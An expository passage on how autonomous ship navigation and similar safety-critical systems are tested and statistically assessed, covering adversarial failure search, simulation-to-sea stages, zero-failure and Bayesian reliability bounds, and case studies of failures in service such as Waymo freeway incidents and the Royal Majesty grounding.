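The distance penalty guides the program towards failures before it has found any, and the likelihood penalty steers it away from implausible ones. Adding the logarithms of each step's probability gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the program gives the most likely failure the highest score of all the runs that end in failure.

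Suppose a motorboat near the invented ship makes five decisions. Each time, it keeps its course with probability 0.9, turns moderately with probability 0.09 or turns sharply with probability 0.01. A failure means the ship and the motorboat pass less than half a nautical mile apart, and R is 100.

| What the motorboat does | Result | Likelihood penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its course throughout | Passes 50 m outside the limit | −0.5 | −50.5 |
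| Makes one moderate turn | Failure | −2.8 | 97.2 |
| Makes five sharp turns | Failure | −23.0 | 77.0 |

The program will rank the single moderate turn higher, which is also the failure an engineer would most want to know about. But this result depends on the chosen numbers. If R were only 10, the five sharp turns would score −13, and the program would rank a scenario that narrowly avoided failure above them, even though they cause one.

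In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel used the method on an earlier version of the software for milliAmpere 2, a small Norwegian passenger ferry that avoids collisions by changing speed. The testing program caused 4,493 failures in 50,000 runs with access to the simulator's internal state, and 4,035 in another 50,000 runs without it. This is encouraging for independent assessors, who may not be allowed to look inside a manufacturer's software.

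The program was steering the other boats and earned a reward for causing trouble, so the ferry would not necessarily fail in 8 or 9 percent of its encounters. The researchers also counted a collision whenever the ferry entered a zone around another boat, which included a safety margin.

At first, most of the failures were boats ramming a stationary ferry. Vatle and colleagues did not consider these the ferry's fault, so they redefined failure to count only collisions in which the ferry was moving. This made the results more useful, but it could hide a real mistake, because a ferry that stops in front of a boat may leave the boat no time to turn. Some of the remaining failures were far-fetched. In one, a boat heading west swung south towards the ferry seven seconds before the collision. The ferry's software updated its picture of the traffic only every four seconds, so it had little chance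 to respond. An engineer has to decide whether a real boat might do this.

Sitorus and colleagues tested a simulated ship made up of separate models for the hull, rudder, engine and other parts. This method, called co-simulation, lets suppliers provide models without revealing how they work. The collision-avoidance system was deliberately simple. It cut the throttle to half, turned right by a fixed angle and dealt with only one threat at a time. The search program controlled two other vessels and could give each of them up to five new waypoints. After more than five days of training on 64 processor cores, it caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. In some of the other 32, the two vessels were too slow or too far away to reach the ship.

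The researchers then changed only the direction the system turned, from right to left, and the number of collisions fell from 68 to 19. Much of this apparent improvement came from using a search program adapted to the old software. After the researchers trained the search program on both versions, it caused collisions in 55 percent of cases with either one. Testers who reuse old stress tests after an update could therefore mistake a similar drop in collisions for a great improvement in safety.

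These figures also don't show which accidents are most likely, because Sitorus and colleagues replaced the likelihood penalty with rewards for the other vessels when they made smooth turns and steered towards the ship. Their results show what happens when two vessels try to cause a collision, which is useful for testing a system's limits but provides little evidence about ordinary traffic.

A search program finds failures faster than random sampling, but only those caused by disturbances it controls, so it should be able to delay messages as well as steer boats.

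### From the simulator to the sea

Each stage of testing replaces something simulated with something real. Porres and colleagues describe three levels of testing, proposed by Lokukaluge Perera. At the first level, all the vessels are simulated. At the second, a real ship or a model sails in restricted waters among simulated vessels. At the third, all the vessels are real and sail in the open sea. Hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real shipboard computer runs the software while a simulator supplies its inputs, fits between the first two levels.

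| Stage | What is real | What it can newly expose |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The navigation software | Wrong decisions |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Also the shipboard computer and its connections | Slow processing, lost or late messages |
| Mixed reality | Also the ship, the wind and the waves | Commands that the ship can't follow |
| Full-scale trial | Also the other vessels and the sensors' view of them | Missed detections, unexpected reactions by other crews |

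Only the early stages are cheap enough for thousands of runs, so a sensible plan uses simulation to find the difficult scenarios and takes a small selection of them through the later stages. If a result changes from one stage to the next, the testers learn that something they left out of the simulation matters.

Mixed-reality trials can test a close encounter without risking a collision between two real ships. In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel installed a market-ready steering system with collision avoidance on a real vessel and sent a simulated ship towards it head-on. The simulator kept a digital twin, a copy of the real vessel, matched to the vessel's movements. The twin was on average 34 centimetres from the correct position, and the data took about 0.27 seconds to reach it. At 12 knots, the simulated ship would travel 1.7 metres in that time,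 which hardly matters when the required passing distance is 926 metres.

The steering system turned the real vessel away from the simulated ship, returned to its route before the danger had passed, then turned away again and made a full circle. When the simulated ship also took avoiding action, the real vessel made two full circles. If the other ship had been real, the crew would probably have taken over well before that, and nobody would have known how the manoeuvre would end.

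However, the simulator supplied the steering system with finished radar tracks and AIS messages, so the trial could not test whether a real radar would have detected the other ship. The vessel was also still moving through real surroundings, and Piotrowski and colleagues had to end one run early because it was heading for port structures, which the system was not designed to avoid.

### Checking the simulator against the sea

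A simulated result is useful only if the real ship would have done nearly the same. Engineers can check this in stages, beginning with the ship's motion. They give the real and simulated ships the same rudder order, in the same wind and current, and compare the turning circles. To check the sensors, they can send out a motorboat with an accurate satellite receiver and record how far away the radar first detects it, how often the radar loses it and how large the position errors are. Then they can recreate whole encounters from the sea trials in the simulator and compare when the ship turned and how close it came to other vessels. They should use different data for this check than they used to adjust the simulator, or the agreement will look better than it is.

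Testers can then use the differences to set the pass mark. Suppose the simulated closest approaches for the invented ship are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60 metres. If the closest approach is 970 metres in the simulator, there is about a 23 percent chance that it would be less than the required 926 metres at sea. Raising the simulator's pass mark to 1,025 metres would cut this chance to 5 percent for a run that only just passes.

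Sensor models need particular care, because they can be wrong in a way that makes the test too easy. Patil and colleagues calculated the radar's range error from the strength of the echo relative to the noise:

σ = c / (2B√(2·SNR))

Here c is the speed of light, B is the radar's bandwidth and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. At the nominal bandwidth of 20 megahertz, c/2B is 7.5 metres. An error of 60 metres implies an SNR of about 0.008, which means the echo is less than a hundredth as strong as the noise. A real radar might well lose such an echo, whereas the simulated one kept reporting a position. The simulation therefore tested how the system handles a vessel reported in the wrong place, but in such heavy rain the greater danger may be that a vessel disappears from the screen.

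IMO holds, with good reason, that simulation should not replace full-scale testing. A match with data collected at sea supports the simulator's accuracy only in similar conditions, and engineers can't safely collect much data on near-collisions or storms. The simulator may also share a mistaken assumption with the navigation software. If both assume that small boats hold their course, for example, every simulated encounter will confirm it. Piotrowski and colleagues note that classification societies, which check ships against technical rules, also require tests on board and at sea.

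### The hazards of a trial

Full-scale trials can themselves cause accidents. In August 2024, a test run in Baltimore ended in a collision while the vessel's collision avoidance was disabled. Testers can have good reasons to switch a function off, such as measuring how well a boat follows a route without interruptions. But people on nearby vessels don't know it is off, and someone on the test team has to do its job until it is back on.

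Boats in the same test can endanger each other. Dawn reported that a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California and that, while officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit its side and vaulted over its deck. In another Navy test a few weeks earlier, an incident involving an autonomous boat threw the captain of a support boat into the water. A safety boat is a sensible precaution for the invented ship's trials, but it puts more people near a system that nobody yet has good reason to trust.

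The trial plan should therefore treat every disabled function as a hazard, name the person who will take over that function, and set the distance at which that person must act. The team should check beforehand that the stop command works even if the navigation software has frozen. The log must show when each function was on. If the invented ship's collision avoidance was off for 100 of its 1,000 trial hours, those 100 hours may provide evidence about its engine and steering, but not about its ability to avoid a boat.

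## Calculating what a clean test record proves

The invented ship completed 10,000 simulated encounters and 1,000 hours of sea trials without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero, because a system that fails occasionally can get through 1,000 hours by luck. Statistics can be used to calculate the highest failure rate at which a clean record is still plausible.

### The zero-failure bound

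If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this probability to 5 percent gives the highest rate at which a system would still pass one time in 20:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

After 1,000 clean hours, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003 per hour, or 18 failures in a year of 6,000 hours. If the collision avoidance was off for 100 of those hours, only 900 hours count and the bound rises to 20 failures a year. The 10,000 simulated encounters give a bound of three failures per 10,000 encounters, or 1.5 a year.

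The ship's own claim was stricter: no more than one failure in 10,000 encounters, with 95 percent confidence. That takes about 30,000 clean encounters. The 10,000 that the testers ran support the claim with only 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent, confidence. Rarer failures take far more testing:

| Target | Clean record needed | Years of service for one ship |
|---|---|---|
| One failure per 10,000 encounters | 30,000 encounters | 6 |
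| One failure per million hours | 3 million hours | 500 |
| One collision per million encounters | 3 million encounters | 600 |

These bounds hold only if each kind of situation is as common in the tests as it will be in service. In service, 1,400 of the ship's 5,000 annual encounters are crossings in which it must give way. If the testers included only 500 such crossings among their 10,000 encounters, the bound for these crossings alone is 3/500, which allows up to 8.4 failures a year. The testers must also notice every failure. If their automatic checks miss half of them, the bound doubles.

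A test plan can allow for some failures. With one failure, the testers need about 47,000 encounters to support the same claim, and with two they need about 63,000. But they have to choose how many failures to allow before the test begins. Suppose they plan for 30,000 clean encounters, then keep testing the same software, extending the test to 47,000 encounters after one failure and to 63,000 after another. A system with a failure rate at the limit has three chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 percent to about 9 percent.

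### From confidence to probability

The shipowner wants to know how likely the ship is to get through next year without a failure. A 95 percent confidence level doesn't answer that question, because it describes the test. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test (the prior) and then updates those probabilities with the results.

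Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for an observer who considers every failure rate equally likely beforehand. After T clean hours, the probability density of the rate λ is Te^(−λT). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all possible rates gives:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ Te^(−λT) e^(−λt) dλ = T/(T + t)

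After 1,000 hours without a failure, the ship has a one in two chance of completing another 1,000 without one, and a one in seven chance of completing a year. The 10,000 simulated encounters raise the chance for the year to 10,000/15,000, or two in three, but only if they are as difficult as real encounters at sea.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic. Nobody thinks a professionally built navigation system is as likely to fail ten times an hour as once a decade. They therefore also give a version with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, that represent earlier knowledge:

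P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^a

With *a* set to 1, *b* works like a credit of failure-free hours. Suppose the assessor of the invented ship thinks the supplier's earlier systems justify a credit of 5,000 hours. The chance of a clean year is then 5,000/11,000, or 45 percent, before the trials and 6,000/12,000, or 50 percent, after them. The trials added five percentage points, and most of the rest came from the credit.

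For very reliable systems, an observer's confidence after a clean test depends almost entirely on their confidence before it. Littlewood and Strigini considered a requirement that a system have an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, and a test in which it ran for 1,000 hours without one. In one of their examples, an observer who accepts the system after the test must have given it a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours before the test began.

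A supplier's record rarely justifies so much confidence. Suppose a development method has produced *n* systems and all met their requirements. Assuming no prior knowledge of the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next system will also meet its requirements at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that chance is six in seven. Even this figure assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

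### Assuming only what can be defended

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify all those probabilities. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a limited belief and then calculates the least favourable result consistent with it.

Suppose the invented ship's developers aimed for one failure in a million encounters, 100 times better than the claim. The assessor is 90 percent confident that they succeeded and has no further opinion. Many priors fit this belief. The least favourable one puts 90 percent of the probability at exactly one in a million and the other 10 percent just above the claimed limit of one in 10,000. A much worse system would probably have failed during the tests, so a clean record is strong evidence against that possibility, but a system just outside the limit is harder to tell from a good one.

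Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the developers' goal, p the claimed limit and n the number of clean encounters. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved that the least favourable result is then:

Confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

| Prior confidence in the goal | Confidence in the claim after 10,000 clean encounters | Clean encounters needed for 95 percent |
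|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 96 percent | 7,500 |
| 50 percent | 73 percent | 29,700 |
| 10 percent | 23 percent | 51,900 |

The invented ship's record is therefore far from sufficient unless the assessor can defend the 90 percent. That number could come from verifying a simple safety subsystem, from the history of similar products, or from simulation. But if the 10,000 simulated encounters helped to justify it, the assessor can't count them again as the test.

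The same pattern appears with cars. Zhao and colleagues found that showing that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver, measured by deaths per mile, would take 69 million fatality-free miles with a strong prior belief and 476 million with a weak one.

A single failure greatly increases the amount of testing required, because a system as good as the developers intended would almost never have failed. Suppose the assessor with 90 percent confidence also accepts that no such system could fail less often than once in 100 million encounters. One failure then raises the required number of encounters from 7,500 to about 100,000, more than twice what the classical calculation requires.

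Moving the ship to a new route also weakens the evidence. Suppose it has completed 7,500 clean encounters on one route and the owner wants to make the same claim on another. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new route is no harder, the method of Zhao and colleagues requires another 2,100 clean encounters. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, it requires about 19,000. This is far more than the original route required because the strong belief that the developers had met their goal applied only to that route. For the new one, the assessor has only a belief about how the two routes compare.

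It is easy to choose a prior that is not conservative enough. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, is not the least favourable for another, such as the expected failure rate. Reusing the first prior for the second question makes the answer too optimistic.

Poor records can have the same effect. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it intervened unnecessarily or missed a danger. They found that even an assessor who tries to use such logs conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. On the invented ship, a log that counts "two wrong decisions" should therefore also show whether the ship made two needless turns or missed two boats.

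### How a rare condition hides

Ten thousand random tests have an 82 percent chance of missing a fault that appears in only one encounter out of 50,000. If the tests miss it, the fault will cause a failure about once in ten years on one ship, but about twice a year in a fleet of twenty identical ships.

The upper bound of three failures in 10,000 encounters is consistent with 15 separate faults of this kind. The testers would need about 150,000 random encounters to have a 95 percent chance of including one particular condition.

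Edward Adams studied large IBM systems and found many faults that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini put these at about a third of the faults, whereas *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) puts them at more than 60 percent. Zhao and colleagues use them to argue that finding more faults does not necessarily make a system much safer. Fixing a dozen 5,000-year faults might do less good than fixing one that causes a failure every five years. They also warn that even a test set with 100 percent coverage by some criterion leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage measures which situations were tested, not how often they occur.

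### Estimating what the tests have not included

Testers can use the Good–Turing method to estimate how much of the traffic in service is of kinds they have never tried. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) traces the method to a 1953 paper by Good. Ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species they have yet to find.

Suppose the invented ship's testers draw their 10,000 encounters at random from service and sort them into types by traffic, weather and sensor condition. Suppose also that 400 types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be a type not yet seen is 400/10,000, or 4 percent. The ship would have about 200 such encounters a year.

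The types seen once are informative because they are the ones the testers nearly missed. A type with probability p is absent from n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected total probability of all the unseen types, as given in *Forking* (2026), a paper on machine learning, is therefore:

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

The expected number of types seen exactly once is Σ np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the unseen probability when n is large.

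The 4 percent is not a failure rate, because the system may handle most of the 200 unfamiliar encounters well. The estimate also depends on how the testers define the categories. If they divide wave height into twenty bands instead of four, more types will occur only once and the estimate will rise. A factor they did not record, such as glare on the water, does not affect it. Real data are also less independent than the formula requires. When *Forking* compared a Good–Turing estimate with the real share of new word sequences in text, the estimate was roughly 6 to 14 percent too low.

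A single test of a type of encounter is also weak evidence that the system can handle it. *Blind-Spot Mass* therefore extends the method to conditions that appear fewer than a chosen number of times. The invented ship's testers might count every type tested fewer than five times. The resulting figure would be well above 4 percent, but the testers would have a better list of what to test next.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to kinds of failure, estimating the probability that the next run will produce a failure unlike any the testers have already seen. Developers can plan for failures they know about but may be unprepared for new ones. A simple Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of runs. The invented ship has had no failures in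 10,000 runs, so this estimate is zero, which is useless here, and the testers need an upper bound on the probability instead.

Li and colleagues provide a bound that remains valid however often testers check it and whenever they stop. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the next run has at least, say, a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing a new kind of failure. Each run without a new kind of failure increases the bettor's money slightly, and each new kind reduces it sharply. If the claim is true, the bettor is unlikely ever to make a large profit, so a large profit is evidence that the chance is lower. On records of AI coding agents, this bound was tighter than a standard Good–Turing bound, even though that one is valid only if testers fix the number of runs in advance.

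### Making rare conditions common

Testers who know about a rare condition can use importance sampling instead of waiting for the condition to occur. They include it in tests far more often than it occurs in service, then reduce its weight in the results. The weight is the condition's probability in service divided by its probability in the tests.

Suppose a tenth of the invented ship's 10,000 tests use the condition that occurs once in 50,000 encounters. Each of those 1,000 tests has a weight of (1/50,000)/(1/10), or 1/5,000. If the system fails in 300 of them, the estimated contribution to the failure rate is 300 × (1/5,000)/10,000, or six failures per million encounters. That is 0.03 failures a year for one ship and 0.6 for the fleet of twenty. Ordinary random sampling would need millions of encounters to measure this rate with any accuracy.

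If the other 9,000 tests are all clean, the bound for ordinary encounters is 3/9,000, more than 50 times the rate just calculated for the rare condition. Importance sampling measures one known danger well but slightly weakens the evidence about everything else.

The result also depends on the traffic model. If the condition occurs once in 5,000 encounters rather than once in 50,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and running more simulations will make it more precise without correcting that error. If the analyst saw the condition twice in 100,000 recorded encounters, a 95 percent confidence interval for its frequency runs from about one in 410,000 to one in 14,000. This uncertainty is much larger than the error from running only 1,000 tests.

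*Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (Huang, Arief and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to measure this uncertainty with little extra computing. An analyst repeatedly draws new samples from the recorded traffic, fits the traffic model to each one and recalculates the failure rate by reweighting the old test results instead of running the simulations again. This shows the effect of having too little data, but it can't reveal boats that are missing from the recordings altogether.

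### The argument that testing can't be enough

No practical amount of testing can verify the most demanding reliability requirements. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

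Redundancy seems to avoid this problem. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions are wrong at the same time. If each version failed once in 10,000 hours and the failures were independent, the system would fail about three times in 100 million hours.

Butler and Finelli object that testers can't establish that the versions fail independently. Suppose two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers would conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it is. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder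 than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely even if the teams that wrote them never spoke to each other.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would require about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, and would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. By the same method, if the invented ship's true failure rate is one in 10,000 encounters, estimating it to within 20 percent would require about 960,000 encounters.

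One answer is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list discussion of the report, Bishop (2016) pointed out that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, so crashes may be the better measure. About a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied under the same heading that this holds only if the cars meet the same conditions, equally often, as the human drivers in the comparison.

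The invented ship's claim follows Bishop's approach by setting a limit on failures rather than collisions, which reduces the required record from 3 million encounters to 30,000. The limit, about 8 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, is also within the range Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability, far from the range where they consider measurement hopeless.

Regulators of aircraft software gave up on setting a numerical reliability requirement. Littlewood and Strigini quote industry guidance that sets none because available methods for estimating the probability of software errors do not give enough confidence. Developers have to follow specified practices instead. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, disagrees with taking this approach in general. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that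 those who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. The invented ship's reliability claim is modest enough that its assessors should ask for a numerical estimate.

### Faster tests

Computers have become much faster since 1993, and ships suit accelerated testing better than aircraft do. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test took a tenth of a second, a system handling ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing to meet their target, but one handling a single input a month could need only 16 days. The invented ship has an encounter about every 72 minutes. If a simulator completes each in one minute, 100 computers can run the 3 million encounters needed for the collision target in three weeks.

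Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but pointed out that the doubt then applies to the test equipment and to the program that decides whether each result is correct.

Doubt about the simulator limits how much confidence clean simulations can justify. Suppose an assessor gives the invented ship's system a 50 percent chance of meeting its claim, and gives the simulator a 10 percent chance of having a flaw that would hide every failure of a system that falls short. Even after an unlimited number of clean simulations, the system could be good, which had a prior probability of 0.5, or it could be bad with its failures hidden, which had a prior probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Confidence in the system therefore cannot exceed 0.5/0.55, or about 91 percent. The three weeks of computing would be better spent comparing the simulator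 with real conditions at sea.

In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues propose a formal measure of how closely risk estimates from synthetic tests match those from real tests. This is a first step towards including the simulator's accuracy in the calculation. They note that no rigorous method yet exists for converting a simulator's realism into a measurable level of risk.

### Proof and architecture

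A mathematical proof covers every input, including ones that occur once in 50,000 encounters. Engineers could prove that the invented ship's software never treats an old position report as newer than the latest one, or that it calculates the closest approach correctly.

Engineers would struggle to prove that a shipboard AI behaves safely, because they would first have to define safe behaviour completely. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. Whether this was correct depends on whom the car endangered. The paper therefore uses a continuous measure, such as the shortest time to a collision, and estimates the probability that it falls below a threshold. Learned components are even harder to verify. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box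 Systems* (2021) uses simulation because the failures of complex models are hard to define formally, and formal verification can't readily cover everything the models might do.

A proof also applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that formal proof tools had improved but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such figures, an assessor has to guess how much confidence a proof deserves.

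*Design for Validation*, a paper on flight-critical systems, recommends designing a system so that its reliability does not directly depend on quantities that engineers can't measure accurately. One way is to let a complex program propose each action while a much simpler one checks it and can switch to a safe fallback. Engineers have a better chance of verifying the simple program thoroughly. *Certified Control* (2021) proposes a verifiable architecture for cars, partly because test mileage had fallen so far short of 275 million miles.

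The mathematics is also better than for two complex programs. Suppose the invented ship's main program fails in one encounter in 10,000, and there is a 1 percent chance that the checker contains any fault. If the checker has no fault, it can't fail, however hard the encounter is. At worst, a faulty checker fails every time the main program does. The probability that both fail in an encounter is therefore at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. This multiplication is valid even though some encounters are harder than others, because the 1 percent is the chance that a fault exists and not a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini regard the chance that a program has no faults, its "probability of perfection", as the proper measure of what proofs and careful development provide.

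But the 1 percent is still a judgement, and the one-in-a-million figure covers only mistakes that the checker could detect from its own inputs. If both programs rely on the same radar track and the radar has failed to detect the boat, even a perfectly written checker will approve the collision course.

### Staged exposure

Some of the evidence can come only from operating the system in service. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that developers need large-scale operation to become confident that a vehicle is safe, but need that confidence to justify operating at that scale. It proposes combining tests with sound engineering, feedback after deployment and a strong safety culture. Kalra and Paddock also call for regulations that can change as evidence accumulates.

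Peter Bishop and colleagues have turned this into a calculation, which Salako and Muhammad call "confidence bootstrapping". The operator starts with limited exposure, and each safe period justifies a longer one. By the formula T/(T + t), the invented ship has a 90 percent chance of completing another T/9 hours without a failure. After 1,000 clean hours, the first stage could therefore last 111 hours and the next 123. After 17 clean stages, the ship would have accumulated about 6,000 hours.

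Dividing the extra 5,000 hours into stages does not make a failure less likely. The chance of completing all 17 stages is 0.9¹⁷, or about one in six, the same as the formula gives for sailing those hours without a break. The stages let the operator keep an officer on the bridge and avoid the most crowded waters while the uncertainty is greatest, and stop after the first failure.

A larger fleet gathers evidence faster. Twenty ships would complete 30,000 encounters in less than four months. But they would also use up the 111 hours of the first stage in under six hours, and every ship would have the same undiscovered faults. The early stages should therefore involve only one ship.

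Prior evidence can lengthen the stages. With the assessor's credit of 5,000 hours, the first stage could last 667 hours instead of 111. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by someone who co-wrote the work on conservative Bayesian inference, still describes strong safety claims as hard to prove and states that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on prior confidence. An owner who wants to move quickly from one ship to twenty therefore needs to justify the 5,000-hour credit before the first ship sails.

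## How a system that passed its tests fails in service

The hypothetical ship fails to give way to a small boat because of a fault that 10,000 simulated encounters and 1,000 hours of sea trials did not expose. Tests also missed faults in robotaxis, a missile battery, a cruise ship and naval drone boats. In most of these cases, investigators could explain how the tests missed the fault, and each kind of fault tends to leave its own traces in the data.

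### Conditions missing from the tests

Engineers use the term distribution shift when a ship meets a different mix of situations in service than in its tests. Even a small shift can greatly increase the failure rate. Suppose that work on a wind farm begins beside the invented ship's route. Of the ship's 5,000 encounters a year, 50 are now with cable layers and guard boats, which never appeared in the tests. If the system fails in a tenth of those 50, it fails five times a year, or once per 1,000 encounters. That is ten times the claimed limit, although the system handles the other 99 percent of its encounters as well as before.

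The clearest recent case is Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. In November 2025 it began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The following April, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more entered closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area by driving between the cones.

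Waymo reported the cause to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in a recall filing for 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both. These faults need different fixes, because better recognition would not help a car that recognises the zone but enters it anyway to avoid another hazard.

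Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returned to the freeways on 25 June. Its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

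The 270 million miles gave so little warning mostly because of what the statistics measure. The human crash rates in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes over roughly 50 million miles, but that those miles included no highway driving either. Waymo also reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents that autumn, so a hundred more like them would not have changed the 82 percent figure.

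Averages can also hide a weak spot even when the data include it. In the institute's study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than human drivers', though the mileage there was limited.

Failures of this kind occur in clusters. Five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Worn-out parts would have failed at scattered times and places, but identical software that encounters the same cones will tend to make the same mistake. On a ship, the logged inputs should also be unlike those in the test scenarios.

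### Equal scores, different behaviour

A neural network can also fail on a condition that the tests included. Many different rules may classify the training images equally well. If neither the training data nor the test score determines which rule the network learns, the problem is underspecified.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The 50 networks scored almost identically on the standard test, but their scores were much further apart on degraded pictures, such as pixelated ones. The researchers found the same pattern in networks that detect eye disease, which diverged on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

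In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Scores on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

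None of these experiments used a ship's camera, but it is easy to see how the same thing could happen at sea. Most photographs of motorboats show a white wake behind the boat. One network may learn to recognise hulls, and another may learn to recognise wakes. Suppose the invented ship's developers test both on 10,000 images, of which 100 show boats without a wake:

| | Network that learned hulls | Network that learned wakes |
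|---|---|---|
| Errors on 9,900 boats with a wake | 98 | 60 |
| Errors on 100 boats without a wake | 2 | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 99 percent | 99 percent |
| Error rate where half the boats have no wake | 1.5 percent | 20 percent |

The developers have no reason to prefer either network if they look only at the overall score. On a route past a bank where anglers drift with their engines off, the second network would miss one boat in five.

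Testers can catch this by scoring each condition separately, but only if they think of wakes as a condition. They can also train several copies of the network and look for images on which the copies disagree, which doesn't require anyone to guess the feature in advance. This also helps after a failure. If ten retrained copies split evenly over the image of the boat that the ship missed, the training data probably didn't determine how to classify it. But the copies may all have learned the same bad rule, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

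### A sensor that fails without an alarm

A sensor that stops sending data is fairly easy to deal with, because the software can detect that the data is missing. A sensor that keeps sending plausible numbers after they stop reflecting real conditions is more dangerous.

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*.

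About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its satellite positioning antenna separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed since the last reliable fix and ignores sideways drift. The receiver marked its output as invalid, but the NTSB found that the engineers had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The autopilot kept the estimated position on the planned track while wind and sea pushed the ship itself west.

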